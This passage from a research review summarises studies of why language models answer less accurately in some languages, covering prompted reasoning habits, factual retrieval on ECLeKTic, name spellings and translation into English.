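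*Beyond the Best Prompt* (Mistry, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Portland State University, tested the idea by prompting models to use these habits. It compared seven prompting conditions on two models in three languages, varying the language of the instructions, the language of the reasoning and whether the prompt described the habits. Reasoning in English with the habits described in the prompt did best on both models and closed the Hindi gap on a Qwen model. But whether the descriptions improved on ordinary CoT depended on the model, so much of the benefit may have come from using English.

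On the weaker model, the share of questions solved by at least one of the seven conditions was up to 20–25 points higher than for the best single condition, and reasoning in the question's language solved some that no other condition did. Part of this gain comes from having seven attempts instead of one. The thesis covers only two models and three languages, so it is modest evidence that good reasoning habits can be prompted, and it doesn't show that lacking them causes the accuracy gap between languages.

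### Why factual questions are different

A model can understand a factual question perfectly and still fail to retrieve the answer. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies such failures with ECLeKTic, a set of questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers one of them, the Kreeda Bharti question, correctly in Hindi but often wrongly in Hebrew.

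The researchers collected 100 answers in each of several languages and found that they scattered around 1992. This suggests that the model was only less certain of the fact outside Hindi. If it had no access to the fact in other languages, its guesses should have ranged over centuries. Across five models, answers in different languages also became more alike when the researchers combined up to ten answers per question. They estimate that about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions showed no consistent language-specific error.

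That estimate may make the models look better than they are. A model that had learned only that Kreeda Bharti is a modern Indian organization might also answer with years around 1992. The researchers also counted a question as free of consistent error if the average answers in the two languages were too similar to tell apart, but a model can meet that standard without having learned the answer.

The study's strongest causal evidence is that restoring the names in a question to their source-language spelling recovered 60–70% of the accuracy Gemini 2.0 models had lost. Failing to recognize a name is a kind of misunderstanding, but here it also keeps the model from retrieving the answer. An unfamiliar spelling isn't always a problem, though. Gemini correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, an Indian pilgrimage site, in almost every language, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi,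 English and Korean.

Translation into English helped less with these questions than with mathematics. The researchers measured how often a model answered a question correctly in both the source language and another language. Translating first raised this score from 23.7% to 36.2% for DeepSeek-R1, but lowered it slightly for GPT-5, from 50.9% to 50.1%. Showing GPT-5 the question in five additional languages raised its score to 54.8%.

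*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found a similar benefit from using several languages. Average accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 38.4% when the model worked in the language of the question to 50.6% when it combined 13 attempts that explored the question in various languages. The model must have stored many of the facts it had failed to give. Accuracy on English questions also rose, from 44.5% to 53.9%, so part of the gain came from extra attempts rather than from overcoming a language barrier.

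Models have other difficulties with factual material besides retrieval. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) asked five models questions about texts they were given, which reduced their need to recall facts. All five still did worse when the same information appeared in other languages, and giving them only the relevant paragraphs didn't narrow the gap. Models can also find an answer but express it badly. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) used questions that require information from two documents. For questions in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, models replied in the wrong language more often when the documents were in other languages, though such replies were less common than factual errors and imprecise answers.

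Translating a question about regional facts into English can make a model less likely to answer it correctly. Romanou and colleagues looked at questions about regional facts that a model answered correctly in only one of two versions, the original or the English translation. The four strongest models got the original right in 61% to 73% of these cases. Translation may help a model understand such a question but make the answer harder to retrieve.
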